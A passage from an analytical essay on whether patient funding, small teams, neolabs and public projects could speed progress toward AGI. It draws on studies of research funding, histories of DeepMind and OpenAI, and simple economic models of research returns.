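The critics argue that researchers would make more important discoveries if a funder supported them for longer and tolerated failure. The best evidence comes from biology. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two but thought the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammals, had almost no chance of working. They gave him the grant but advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. When he applied for a renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."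 The work won him a share of the 2007 Nobel prize.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tells this story and examines whether scientists take more gambles like Capecchi's when funders permit them. It compares ordinary NIH grants with appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large medical charity.

| | NIH grant | Howard Hughes appointment |
|---|---|---|
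| What it supports | A project with defined results | A scientist, who may change direction |
| Usual length | Three to five years | Five years, typically renewed at least once |
| After failure | Renewal is difficult | The first review is lenient, and funding continues for two years if the scientist loses the post |
| Feedback | Written comments of varying quality | Detailed review by leading scientists, and annual meetings |

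The institute chooses outstanding scientists, so comparing them with average ones would reveal little about the effect of its funding. Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 scientists it appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They estimated each person's chance of being appointed from information such as sex, field, earlier funding and number of highly cited papers. They then removed people with no good match in the other group, which left 69 appointees and 348 prize winners.

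They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled appointees. Each prize winner's weight was proportional to *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is their estimated chance of appointment, so someone with a 50% chance counted as one person and someone with a 10% chance as a ninth of a person. Finally, they compared how much each group's output had changed since before the appointments, which removes any fixed difference in talent.

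Appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%. It raised the number among the 5% most cited by 55%, and the number among the top 1% by 97%. The appointees also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. Azoulay and colleagues see the extra failures as a sign of greater risk-taking. But the appointees were publishing more of everything, so the proportion of failures hardly changed:

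1.35 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 0.97

By the same calculation, the proportion of papers in the top 1% rose by about 42%. The subjects of the appointees' papers are better evidence of exploration than the failures. Appointees used newer keywords than the prize winners did, and about 10% less of their vocabulary overlapped with their earlier work.

The two groups produced similar numbers of papers for about three years, and the appointees began to produce more only after four or five. A funder who judged them after three years would have concluded that the money had made no difference.

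The institute didn't assign its appointments at random, and its judges may have picked scientists who were about to branch out anyway. Its appointees also had larger budgets than NIH-funded scientists, so Azoulay and colleagues cannot fully separate the effect of better terms from that of more money. Per dollar, the appointees published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. Their change of subjects is evidence that the terms mattered, because a scientist with a larger budget could have done more of the same research.

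### Whether smaller teams are more original

Carmack wants a small organisation as well as patient investors, and Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, found evidence in his favour. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. To measure how far a paper had replaced earlier work, they sorted later papers into those that cite only the new paper (*i*), those that cite both it and the sources it relied on (*j*), and those that cite only the older sources (*k*). The score is:

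D = (*i* − *j*) ÷ (*i* + *j* + *k*)

Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its sources, 20 cite both the paper and its sources, and 20 cite only the sources. Then D is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4. A score near 1 means researchers treat the paper as a new starting point, while a score near −1 means they see it as a development of older work. Nobel Prize-winning papers were on average among the 2% most disruptive.

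Of the papers with a single author, 8.6% were among the 5% most disruptive, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. Large teams had more highly cited papers, but these usually developed ideas that were already popular. The difference in disruptiveness persisted when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes, so it isn't just that original people prefer small teams.

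They also found that the pattern did not hold consistently in engineering or computer science journals, which makes its relevance to AI less certain. Computer scientists mostly publish at conferences, which the database of papers left out, so the exception may reflect missing data. Software projects did show the pattern, though the sample covered only 26,900 projects from 2011 to 2014.

The other complication is that small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. Reviewers may choose cautious proposals, or scientists may write cautious proposals because they expect reviewers to prefer them. A team may also feel bound to do what it promised. Any of these explanations would fit Capecchi's experience, and they suggest that giving grants to smaller teams would not be enough.

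Researchers disagree about the effect of team size. In a new preprint, Bili Zheng and Jianhua Hou attribute disruption to how collaborators work together and treat team size as mostly a proxy for that, according to the blog post *Small teams disrupt?* (2026). The sociologist Jason Owen-Smith, who helped devise the disruption score, told The Scientist that science needs both large teams to develop ideas and small ones to take risks. Evans goes further in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, advising funders to act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely separate projects, most of which will fail.

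### How far these findings apply to AI

The advances in the table above fit the findings on team size fairly well. Teams of two or three people developed backpropagation, LSTM, AlexNet and attention. The transformer's team of eight was larger but still small by company standards. The expense came later, when companies used these methods to train huge models.

Many AI researchers now face that expense much earlier, because some methods work only at scale. In 2007 the most common NIH grant averaged $225,000 a year before overheads. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 13 AI chips for a year. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 would take about 25 years of grant money. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute spent almost $700 million a year, about 7% of the cost of a $10 billion training run. A long grant gives an AI researcher much less freedom than it gives a biologist unless the funder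 also provides computing power.

Expensive experiments also make failure harder to tolerate. A funder who supports 100 biologists can accept that 90 will find nothing remarkable. A laboratory that can afford only one very large training run a year can't spread its risk that way. It can still let many small experiments fail before choosing what to scale up, and lenient terms would probably help most at that stage.

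Companies can offer such terms too. Azoulay and colleagues cite Lerner and Wulf, who found that companies' patents were more heavily cited when their research heads received more long-term rewards. Short-term rewards made no difference. They also cite Tian and Wang's finding that start-ups were more innovative when their investors tolerated failure. These results are only associations, since successful companies may find it easier to be patient. But they suggest that the length of a funder's commitment can matter more than whether the funder is a charity or a company.

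Patient funding may take effect too late to speed up AGI. If AI researchers responded as slowly as the biologists, a programme that began in 2027 would show its first advantage in 2031 or 2032. If the trend forecasters are right, AGI may already exist by then. Patient funding has more time to affect the date if AGI is still decades away.

### What the older critics did not foresee

When Marcus criticised the large companies in 2017, he did not foresee that a general system could become the product. A company that sells one model to programmers, lawyers and translators can usually earn more by making it more general. Companies had much less reason to make their systems more general when each product needed its own.

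Companies now name AGI as their aim. OpenAI had done so in its charter by 2018, and it discusses its progress openly, as in *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead*, an episode of its podcast in which its chief scientist talks about AGI and automating scientific discovery. Such statements help a company attract investors and staff, so they are weak evidence of what it works on. Its sales of general-purpose models are better evidence, because they show that building general systems earns money.

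But a company can aim for AGI and still neglect the research that would produce it. A new method often performs worse at first than a mature one, and a manager who must release a better model within months has good reason to improve the old one. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek* (2026) summarises an interview with Tworek, a researcher who left OpenAI after nearly seven years. He thinks the whole industry is stuck on an approach that is good but not the best, as Carmack feared, and that the most interesting work now happens outside the big laboratories.

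Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, disagrees. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he expects capabilities to keep rising quickly. He says a new technique such as reasoning leaves room for rapid gains from more computing power, more data and greater efficiency. If he is right, companies lose little by concentrating on existing methods.

Tworek's career is evidence for both sides. He led much of the work that produced o1, so a large company supported a new direction and put it into a product, but he left because he thought he could explore more freely elsewhere. The critics are no longer right that companies avoid AGI, but they are still right that companies neglect alternatives to the leading methods. How much that neglect delays AGI depends on whether the leading methods stall. Since Chollet made his accusation, systems built on language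 models have learned to solve his puzzles and then his unfamiliar games, which makes a long delay less likely than it seemed in 2024.

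## What independent laboratories and public projects have achieved

Donors, patient investors and governments have paid for research that critics say universities and ordinary companies neglect. Two independent laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI, made major advances and then gave up much of their independence to get money and computing power. Public projects have achieved less so far, and most neolabs are too young to judge.

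### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Hassabis and Legg had met as researchers at University College London. According to Legg, Hassabis argued that if they stayed in academia, they would spend years teaching and applying for grants before either of them ran a sizeable group, whereas investors could pay for a team and its computers straight away. Peter Thiel and Elon Musk were among the early backers.

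In December 2013 DeepMind published a system that learned to play seven Atari games from the screen image and the score. It beat earlier programs at six of the games and an expert human player at three. Large companies were then using neural networks mainly to recognise speech and images, so this is a fair example of patient investors funding work that those companies had passed over.

Google bought DeepMind the following month for a reported £400 million. Hassabis has said that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, told him that building a company rich enough to pay for AGI might take his whole career, and that Google already had the money. DeepMind's founders got Google to promise that it would set up an ethics board and keep their technology out of military use.

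*The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control AGI. Google refused, and the talks ended that year. DeepMind was in a poor position to bargain because it had lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent group had written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed in the same year.

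In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its own research group, Google Brain. Hassabis gave up the daily running of the combined organisation in August 2026, as he and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told its staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. His successor reports to Pichai and is responsible for frontier research as well as the Gemini models and app. Hassabis wrote that the laboratory had become "the AI engine room of Google".

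DeepMind continued to do long-term research after the sale. It used Google's money to build AlphaGo and AlphaFold, though neither was likely to pay for itself soon. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, and its backers pledged $1 billion. By OpenAI's account, donors eventually gave a little over $130 million. In 2018 OpenAI used some of this money to develop the first GPT model, which took a month to train on eight graphics chips. OpenAI showed before Google did how much a transformer could learn by predicting ordinary text, but Google published its own language model, BERT, four months later.

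OpenAI's leaders say they stopped relying on donations because of the cost of computing. In 2017 they worked out that AGI might take billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. In 2019 they set up a for-profit arm whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and supplied the chips on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.

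By the end of 2024 the cap on profits had become an obstacle too. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors investing that much wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank made part of a $40 billion funding round conditional on a new structure. In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The original non-profit kept the power to appoint the company's board but owned only about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft.

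The most important work OpenAI did as a donor-funded laboratory cost little. OpenAI needed investors to scale that work up, and each time it raised more money, the non-profit's share of the result shrank.

### OpenCog and SingularityNET

Goertzel started OpenCog in 2008 as an open-source version of software that his company Novamente had written. Commercial work and grants, including some from the Hong Kong government, supported a small team. The team demonstrated virtual pets that learned tricks and characters that explored simple game worlds. Hanson Robotics used some of the software in its humanoid robot Sophia. None of this came close to the AGI toddler that Goertzel had planned.

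In December 2017 Ben Goertzel's new organisation, SingularityNET, raised about $36 million in roughly a minute by selling digital tokens to the public. This was more than the $25 million over five years that his 2010 plan for an AI with a toddler's abilities had called for. But SingularityNET had promised its buyers an online market where AI programs would trade services, and it had to build that as well.

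Three years later, Goertzel again considered lack of funding one of the main obstacles, according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* He thought his company could "fairly likely" reach human-level AGI in five to seven years, between 2025 and 2027, if it raised "reasonable funding" for Hyperon, a rewritten version of OpenCog. He expected progress with deep neural networks to stall fairly soon, and he thought Microsoft and Google were wasting resources on "intellectual dead ends".

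SingularityNET released an early test version of Hyperon in 2024, but Goertzel has not shown a system with near human-level ability. Because he never said how much funding would be reasonable, he can still attribute this to a lack of funding. His prediction about neural networks has been less accurate, since the companies he dismissed now have models that can learn the rules of unfamiliar games and work through long programming tasks.

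### How many neolabs there are

Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion. Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, has a much higher figure. Its report, which appears in Chinese in Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), counts 119 neolabs with $94.3 billion invested since 2024. The two counts give almost exactly the same average:

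$23 billion ÷ 29 ≈ $94.3 billion ÷ 119 ≈ $790 million per laboratory

The totals differ because Leonis counts more companies, not because it finds more money in each. Its list includes humanoid robot makers, defence firms, drug discovery companies and the French developer Mistral, which has about $400 million in annual revenue. Few of these would count as neolabs under a definition that requires putting research before products.

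Radical Ventures, another investor, counts more than 40 neolabs with a combined $40 billion. It attributes only $15 billion of that to labs pursuing general intelligence, which is probably the most useful figure for a question about AGI. But both firms invest in AI start-ups, and Radical Ventures helped lead the funding of one of the best-known neolabs, so they benefit if the category looks large and successful.

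Neolabs have produced little that outsiders can examine. Fewer than 35% of the 29 on *The Economist*'s list had released a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published code. Sixteen of the 119 on Leonis's list disclosed revenue.

### Five neolabs

The table covers five prominent neolabs. The figures for Sutskever's laboratory, SSI, come from Singh, and the rest come from Ámbito's *Neolabs*, The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* and Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026).

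| Laboratory | Founder | Money raised | Research bet | Shown so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Ilya Sutskever | About $8 billion, much of it unconfirmed | Mostly secret | No product or public demonstration |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | About $1 billion | Models that predict how the physical world behaves | No product when it raised the money |
| Flapping Airplanes | Ben and Asher Spector, with others | About $1.2 billion | Training with much less data and computing power | No product for sale |
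| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | $2 billion | Models that customers can adapt | A training service and two generations of models |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean and three others | $1.2 billion | Automating the cycle of experiments | Its own report of early results |

SSI is the clearest test of patient funding, because it has told investors that it will not sell anything until it has built superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. In July 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, invested a "substantial" sum in SSI. The two companies did not say how much, so the $8 billion total relies on *The Economist*'s figure of $5 billion for Nvidia's investment.

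SSI and Nvidia's announcement, *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership*, says the deal will give SSI about ten times its previous computing power, and that Nvidia invested after seeing some of SSI's closely guarded research. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Nvidia's investment is slightly better evidence of this than his word, because Nvidia has experts who could judge what they saw, but Nvidia also gains a large customer. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports that SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and quotes Sutskever as saying that the research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

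AMI Labs raised its money in March 2026. LeCun had worked on world models at Meta for years before he left. In 2025 his group published V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from more than a million hours of video and could plan simple movements for a robot arm after training on only about 62 hours of robot data. AMI may take this approach further than Meta would have, but Meta funded the early work.

Flapping Airplanes is trying to develop AI that needs less data and computing power. The large companies have less reason to try this because they can already afford enormous amounts of both. Ben Spector, aged 25, took leave from his doctorate at Stanford to start the laboratory. When he met investors in late 2025, he had no idea for a hit product and no near-term plan to make money, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. They gave him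 $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion later in the year. His co-founder Asher Spector says that getting even 10% more out of each chip would be valuable. A company with $100 billion worth of chips would gain the equivalent of another $10 billion worth. The laboratory plans to sell its technology once it works, so the large companies might be the first to benefit.

Thinking Machines, which Murati founded in February 2025 after leaving OpenAI, is more like an ordinary company. Within months it was selling Tinker, a service that lets other developers adapt existing models. It has published useful technical research, including a way to make a language model give identical answers whenever it receives the same question. Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, reports that the laboratory admitted its first model was not the best available. Its second, Inkling 2 Small,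 scored 31 on an index that combines several benchmarks, well behind the leading companies' models. Thinking Machines gave it a mixture-of-experts design and trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, methods its larger rivals also use.

Thinking Machines Lab has also had trouble keeping its founders. In January 2026 its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, left for OpenAI in a dispute that Fortune (2026) took as a sign that new laboratories struggle to compete with established ones. Lilian Weng left in the summer, the fourth co-founder to do so within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). She returned to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. Investors seem unworried, as The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported in September that the laboratory was discussing a valuation of at least $40 billion,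 compared with $12 billion in 2025.

Discovery Loop is the newest of the five. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 with three long-standing colleagues and announced its $1.2 billion seed round on 2 December, when it had 43 staff. That is about $28 million per employee. The laboratory wants AI agents to propose a hypothesis, run the experiment, assess the result and learn from it, starting with machine learning itself. Dean says the agents have completed more than 5,000 rounds of improvement and that his staff are at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows. Infobae notes that he gave no data to support the productivity claim. Inc. Russia says there is no evidence yet that the system can develop stronger models entirely by itself.

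OpenAI and Anthropic are already trying to automate AI research, with far more computing power than Discovery Loop. If Discovery Loop succeeds, it will have moved faster than the large companies in the same direction. That could make AGI arrive sooner, but it would not support the argument that the large companies are pursuing the wrong approach.

### Focused research organisations

A focused research organisation is a non-profit with a single technical goal, a full-time team and a fixed lifespan, usually about five years. The biologist Sam Rodriques and the physicist Adam Marblestone proposed the idea in 2020 for projects too large for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a start-up. They envisioned teams of perhaps 10 to 30 people and budgets of tens of millions of dollars. Marblestone now runs Convergent Research, which sets up such organisations.

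The focused research organization most relevant to AI is the Lean FRO, which since 2023 has developed Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura began the language at Microsoft in 2013, but keeping it fast, reliable and easy to use is dull work that brings little academic credit or revenue. AI developers have since used Lean to train and test their systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for instance, wrote its proofs in Lean when it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Lean FRO has therefore helped the large companies make progress without competing with them.

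FutureHouse, the non-profit that Rodriques runs, has taken on the broader task of building an AI scientist. In 2025 its AI system Robin proposed an existing eye drug, ripasudil, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested the experiments and analysed the data, and people did the laboratory work. Later that year, after about two years as a non-profit, FutureHouse created a company, Edison Scientific, to develop and sell its AI scientist. OpenAI had made a similar move after just over three years as a non-profit.

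### Public projects

Japan's Fifth Generation programme ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost about ¥54 billion, a little over $400 million at the time. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted computers that could reason, hold a conversation and draw on large stores of knowledge. It borrowed researchers from the country's main electronics companies and put them in a central institute in Tokyo.

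The researchers based the whole project on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Given that Ken is Aya's father, Aya is Mio's mother, and a parent's father is a grandfather, the computer can deduce that Ken is Mio's grandfather. The institute built special machines to do this quickly, with up to 512 processors working at once.

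The machines worked, but the project did not achieve its larger aims. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that specialised ones lost much of their advantage, and few customers wanted logic programs. The machines also could not converse freely, because nobody can write down all the facts and rules that a conversation depends on. The ministry made the software available for free in 1992.

Marcus and Voss want funders to commit to AGI for many years, and Japan's government did roughly that. The commitment protected the researchers from commercial pressure but held them to a method they chose at the start. When neural networks became popular again in the mid-1980s, the institute continued with logic. The ministry included neural networks only in its next programme, which began in 1992.

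The American Genesis Mission has a broader aim than AGI. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI models, aiming to double the productivity of American research within ten years. The department announced more than $320 million for the work the next month, and 24 organisations agreed to collaborate, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One of the planned supercomputers, Solstice, would have 100,000 Nvidia chips. One year is too short to judge progress towards a ten-year target, but the government has clearly chosen to work with the companies rather than build a rival to them.

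Europe's plans for a "CERN for AI" have mostly become plans for data centres. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and compared the scheme to CERN. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest. The gigafactories would give researchers and companies somewhere to run their models, but would not have the shared scientific mission that Marcus wanted. RAISE, a virtual research institute that the Commission launched in November 2025, is closer to his idea. Its pilot budget was €107 million, roughly 1% of the cost of a $10 billion training run.

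In 2022 more than 1,000 volunteers completed BLOOM, a large language model that works in 46 languages, using computing time worth an estimated €3 million on a French government supercomputer. BLOOM was about the same size as GPT-3, used broadly the same design and came out two years later. It gave outside researchers a large model they could study, but it did not introduce a better way of building one.

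### Who controls the computing power

Investors in neolabs know how DeepMind and OpenAI turned out, and most neolabs have tried a different arrangement, getting computing power from a supplier that owns a small stake in them instead of selling themselves to a technology company. Radical Ventures says computing power usually makes up well over half of a neolab's spending, and that guaranteed access to it for several years is now harder to get than money. As a result, Nvidia has become the most active investor, with shares in 34 of the 119 companies on Leonis's list, more than any venture firm.

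Google's parent, Alphabet, took part in Discovery Loop's seed round, and Google will be the laboratory's cloud partner. Alphabet has also invested in SSI, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026), so SSI's shareholders now include both of the main rival chip designers, Nvidia and Alphabet.

A laboratory that depends on a supplier has more freedom than one that has an owner. Nvidia sells chips whichever research idea succeeds, so it has little reason to tell SSI what to study. Google, by contrast, needed DeepMind to help it compete with OpenAI. But a supplier still decides who gets chips when they are scarce, and it is unlikely to favour research that would make them unnecessary.

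Investors also limit how long a laboratory can put off making money. Sina Tech gives Leonis's example of a superintelligence laboratory that is worth $32 billion today and needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything. If it ends up worth $100 billion, today's investors make only about 2.5 times their money, because later investors will own part of the company. For today's investors to make ten times their money, it would have to be worth nearly $400 billion. A laboratory with those investors can ignore small products, but it can hardly settle for an important discovery that earns nothing.

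Leonis compares neolabs with biotechnology companies, which also raise money for years before they have a product. A drug company has to pass a series of clinical trials, and its value rises or falls with the results. Neolabs have no equivalent, so a famous new recruit or a popular funding round can raise a neolab's valuation when nobody outside has seen any progress. In late 2025 Thinking Machines sought a valuation of $50 billion, about four times its previous one, but did not complete the deal. With so little evidence, investors may keep funding a failed idea or abandon a good one when the mood changes.

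When a neolab runs out of money or confidence, its staff usually go back to the large companies. Suleyman left Google in 2022 to start Inflection, which raised $1.3 billion in 2023. Nine months later, Microsoft hired him and most of his staff. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, and part of his team at Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). He left again in June 2026, for OpenAI. Being able to return makes it less risky for a researcher to try an unusual idea, but the large companies also get back many of the people best able to challenge them.

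### Whether patience has paid off

DeepMind's Atari system and OpenAI's first GPT model are the best evidence that laboratories with patient backers and modest computing power can find something large companies have missed. DeepMind took about three years to produce its system and OpenAI took two and a half to produce its model. SSI has had about two and a half years, Thinking Machines less than two and Discovery Loop four months. Going by those precedents, only SSI has had time to produce a comparable result, and it may be keeping one secret.

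DeepMind and OpenAI are also famous because they succeeded. Vicarious, another company that wanted to build AGI, started in California in the same year as DeepMind and had Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos among its backers. It used ideas from the brain to try to build systems that learn from very little data, much as some neolabs do now. In 2017 it published a system in *Science* that could read the distorted letters websites use to block bots. On a related test of reading text in photographs, the system did better than a neural network trained on 300 times as much data. The advantage did not carry over to broader tasks. Vicarious turned to industrial robots, and an Alphabet company bought it in 2022 for a reported $100 million.

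Vicarious had about twelve years and some of the richest backers in the world, so impatience does not explain its outcome. Its method worked on small problems, but other researchers did not find a way to scale it up. Flapping Airplanes could face the same difficulty, although it has much better hardware and can build on what the field has learned from language models.

No neolab has yet published an advance comparable to the transformer or to OpenAI's reasoning models. Several are improving methods that the large companies already use, and are not really trying to find such an advance. SSI and Flapping Airplanes will be better evidence of whether neolabs can produce one, because both say they are working on ideas the large companies have neglected, and both now have enough money to test those ideas on large models.

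## How far money and organisation could move the date

Several neolabs now have billions of dollars to spend on neglected ideas, but it is hard to say how many years that money might save, and forecasters have rarely asked. One exception is *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), which surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference for people working on AGI held in Washington DC in March 2009.

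### What AGI researchers expected from money in 2009

Twenty-one people each estimated when AI would reach four milestones, including passing a Turing test and doing Nobel-quality science, and how those dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Eleven of them worked or studied at universities, six as doctoral students. Eight came from independent laboratories, information technology organisations and large companies. The other two were a non-profit administrator and a patent attorney.

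AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* puts the median estimates for AI passing the Turing test without extra funding at a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Assuming extra funding changed respondents' answers by only a few years. Some forms mistakenly gave the amount as $1 billion, less than intended, so the survey may understate the effect respondents would have expected from the full amount.

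Many respondents thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers, who would not need much money. Many also feared that funders would choose the wrong projects. Several expected a flood of money to slow the field down, because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration. One thought the money would lead to corruption and the suppression of dissent. Another argued that researchers build each generation of tools with the previous one, which takes time however much anyone spends.

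Several people recommended modest grants to groups with different approaches instead of one crash programme, and cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a warning. In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) also found that respondents were most sceptical of massive funding when it went to only a few approaches. Goertzel and colleagues considered these doubts sincere because the respondents would have gained most from extra money. But researchers with unfashionable methods might have expected the money to go to others.

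The survey asked how dangerous it would be if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first AGI, but not which of the three would finish first.

Money on roughly the imagined scale has since arrived. Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). AI has also passed one version of the Turing test well before 2040. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. This doesn't show that the median was wrong, because the 2009 interviewers had encouraged people who asked to think of a one-hour test, which is harder. No one can know when a system would have passed without the money, either.

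The respondents were right about tools, since no budget in 2009 could have bought today's chips. They were half right about theory, since small teams found many of the main ideas but companies then spent billions of dollars turning them into today's systems. Their fear for dissenting views has some support, because research has narrowed and companies publish less. Their preference for many modest grants looks weaker, because companies put most of their money into one family of methods and those methods have improved quickly. The advice could still prove right if language models stall, because few alternatives have had enough money to mature.

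### A simple model of funding and time

A small model shows why people can agree about the amount of money and disagree about the years it saves. Suppose AGI needs *S* years of work that has to happen in sequence and *P* years of work that people can share out. If funding rises *k*-fold, the total time is:

*T* = *S* + *P* ÷ *k*^λ

The sequential part includes waiting for one training run to finish before designing the next, or for one idea to make another conceivable. The exponent λ measures the return to adding researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, because people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Doubling the rate of progress takes twice the effort if λ is 1, and four times the effort if λ is 0.5.

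Suppose a project that would take 20 years at its present funding received ten times as much money. With λ at 0.5, the work that people can share out would go about 3.2 times as fast. If that work made up half of the 20 years, the project would take 10 + 10 ÷ 3.2, or about 13 years. If it made up 18 of the 20, the project would take 2 + 18 ÷ 3.2, or about 8 years. These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has measured *S* or *P* for AGI, and Deutsch would say that nobody can, because the sequential part includes an idea that no one has had.

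Money changes *k*, while organisation can change both *S* and λ. Secrecy, for example, lengthens *S* by causing waits and lowers λ by leading people to repeat each other's failures. If better coordination raised λ from 0.5 to 0.7 in the second project, tenfold funding would cut the time to 5.6 years instead of 7.7, at no extra cost.

### What studies say about the return to research

Economists usually describe research with a similar exponent. In a standard equation, the efficiency of the best methods, *A*, grows at the rate θ*R*^λ ÷ *A*^β. Here *R* is research effort, θ is a constant, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If effort stays level, the time needed to get from a starting efficiency *A*₀ to a target *A*₁ is:

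*t* = (*A*₁^β − *A*₀^β) ÷ (βθ*R*^λ)

*R* appears only in the denominator, so multiplying effort by *k* divides the time by *k*^λ, as in the simple model. A forecaster therefore needs a value for λ to estimate the effect of more money.

Published values are uncertain. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.4 for software research in one calculation and 0.14 in another. The table shows how long the two 20-year projects would take with ten times the money.

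| λ | 10 years sequential, 10 shared | 2 years sequential, 18 shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 17.2 years | 15.0 years |
| 0.4 | 14.0 years | 9.2 years |
| 0.5 | 13.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 1 | 11.0 years | 3.8 years |

Researchers have better estimates of the ratio λ ÷ β, the long-run return to research effort. *GATE* uses 1.25, based on studies of software in fields such as computer vision and chess. But the ratio alone is not enough to work out how much time extra money would save. It is 1.25 whether λ is 0.4 and β is 0.32 or λ is 0.8 and β is 0.64, yet tenfold funding would speed up the shared work 2.5-fold in the first case and 6.3-fold in the second.

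The return on research effort is easy to misestimate. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) examines Stockfish, a chess program whose efficiency grew 55% a year while the effort put into it grew 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4, but a fuller statistical model gives about 0.83. The estimates differ because dividing the rates works only if growth has been steady for long enough.

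The estimates for both projects in the table also assume that funding would otherwise have stayed level, but the main inputs to AI research have been growing about threefold a year. If that growth would have continued, a tenfold increase today gives the field the resources it would have had anyway in about 2.1 years, so it can bring AGI forward by at most that long, whatever the value of λ. If the inputs were growing by only 50% a year, the limit would be 5.7 years. A donor's money could therefore matter more after the companies' growth slows, which Todd expects around 2030.

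### Whether AI researchers could replace computing power

Automated research would give a company far more research labour without hiring anyone, but the extra labour might have too few chips for its experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

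They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far companies change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. If researchers' wages doubled relative to the price of computing power, a company with an elasticity of 2 would use four times as much computing power per researcher. A company with an elasticity of zero would keep the same mix, because it needs the two in fixed proportions.

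Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model when they estimated how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. The first version counts total research computing power and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labour can replace much of it. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of the leading models, and it gives −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean labour cannot replace these experiments.

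The two versions differ because models grew so quickly. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought far more computing power per person, which looks like substitution of computing power for staff. But tests close to full size became more expensive relative to staff, and companies kept paying for them, which suggests the tests were essential.

The two estimates have very different implications. Suppose AI systems give a company 100 times as much research labour while its computing power stays the same. If the two inputs start out equally important, an elasticity of 2.58 implies about 35 times as much effective research effort, while an elasticity of zero implies no increase.

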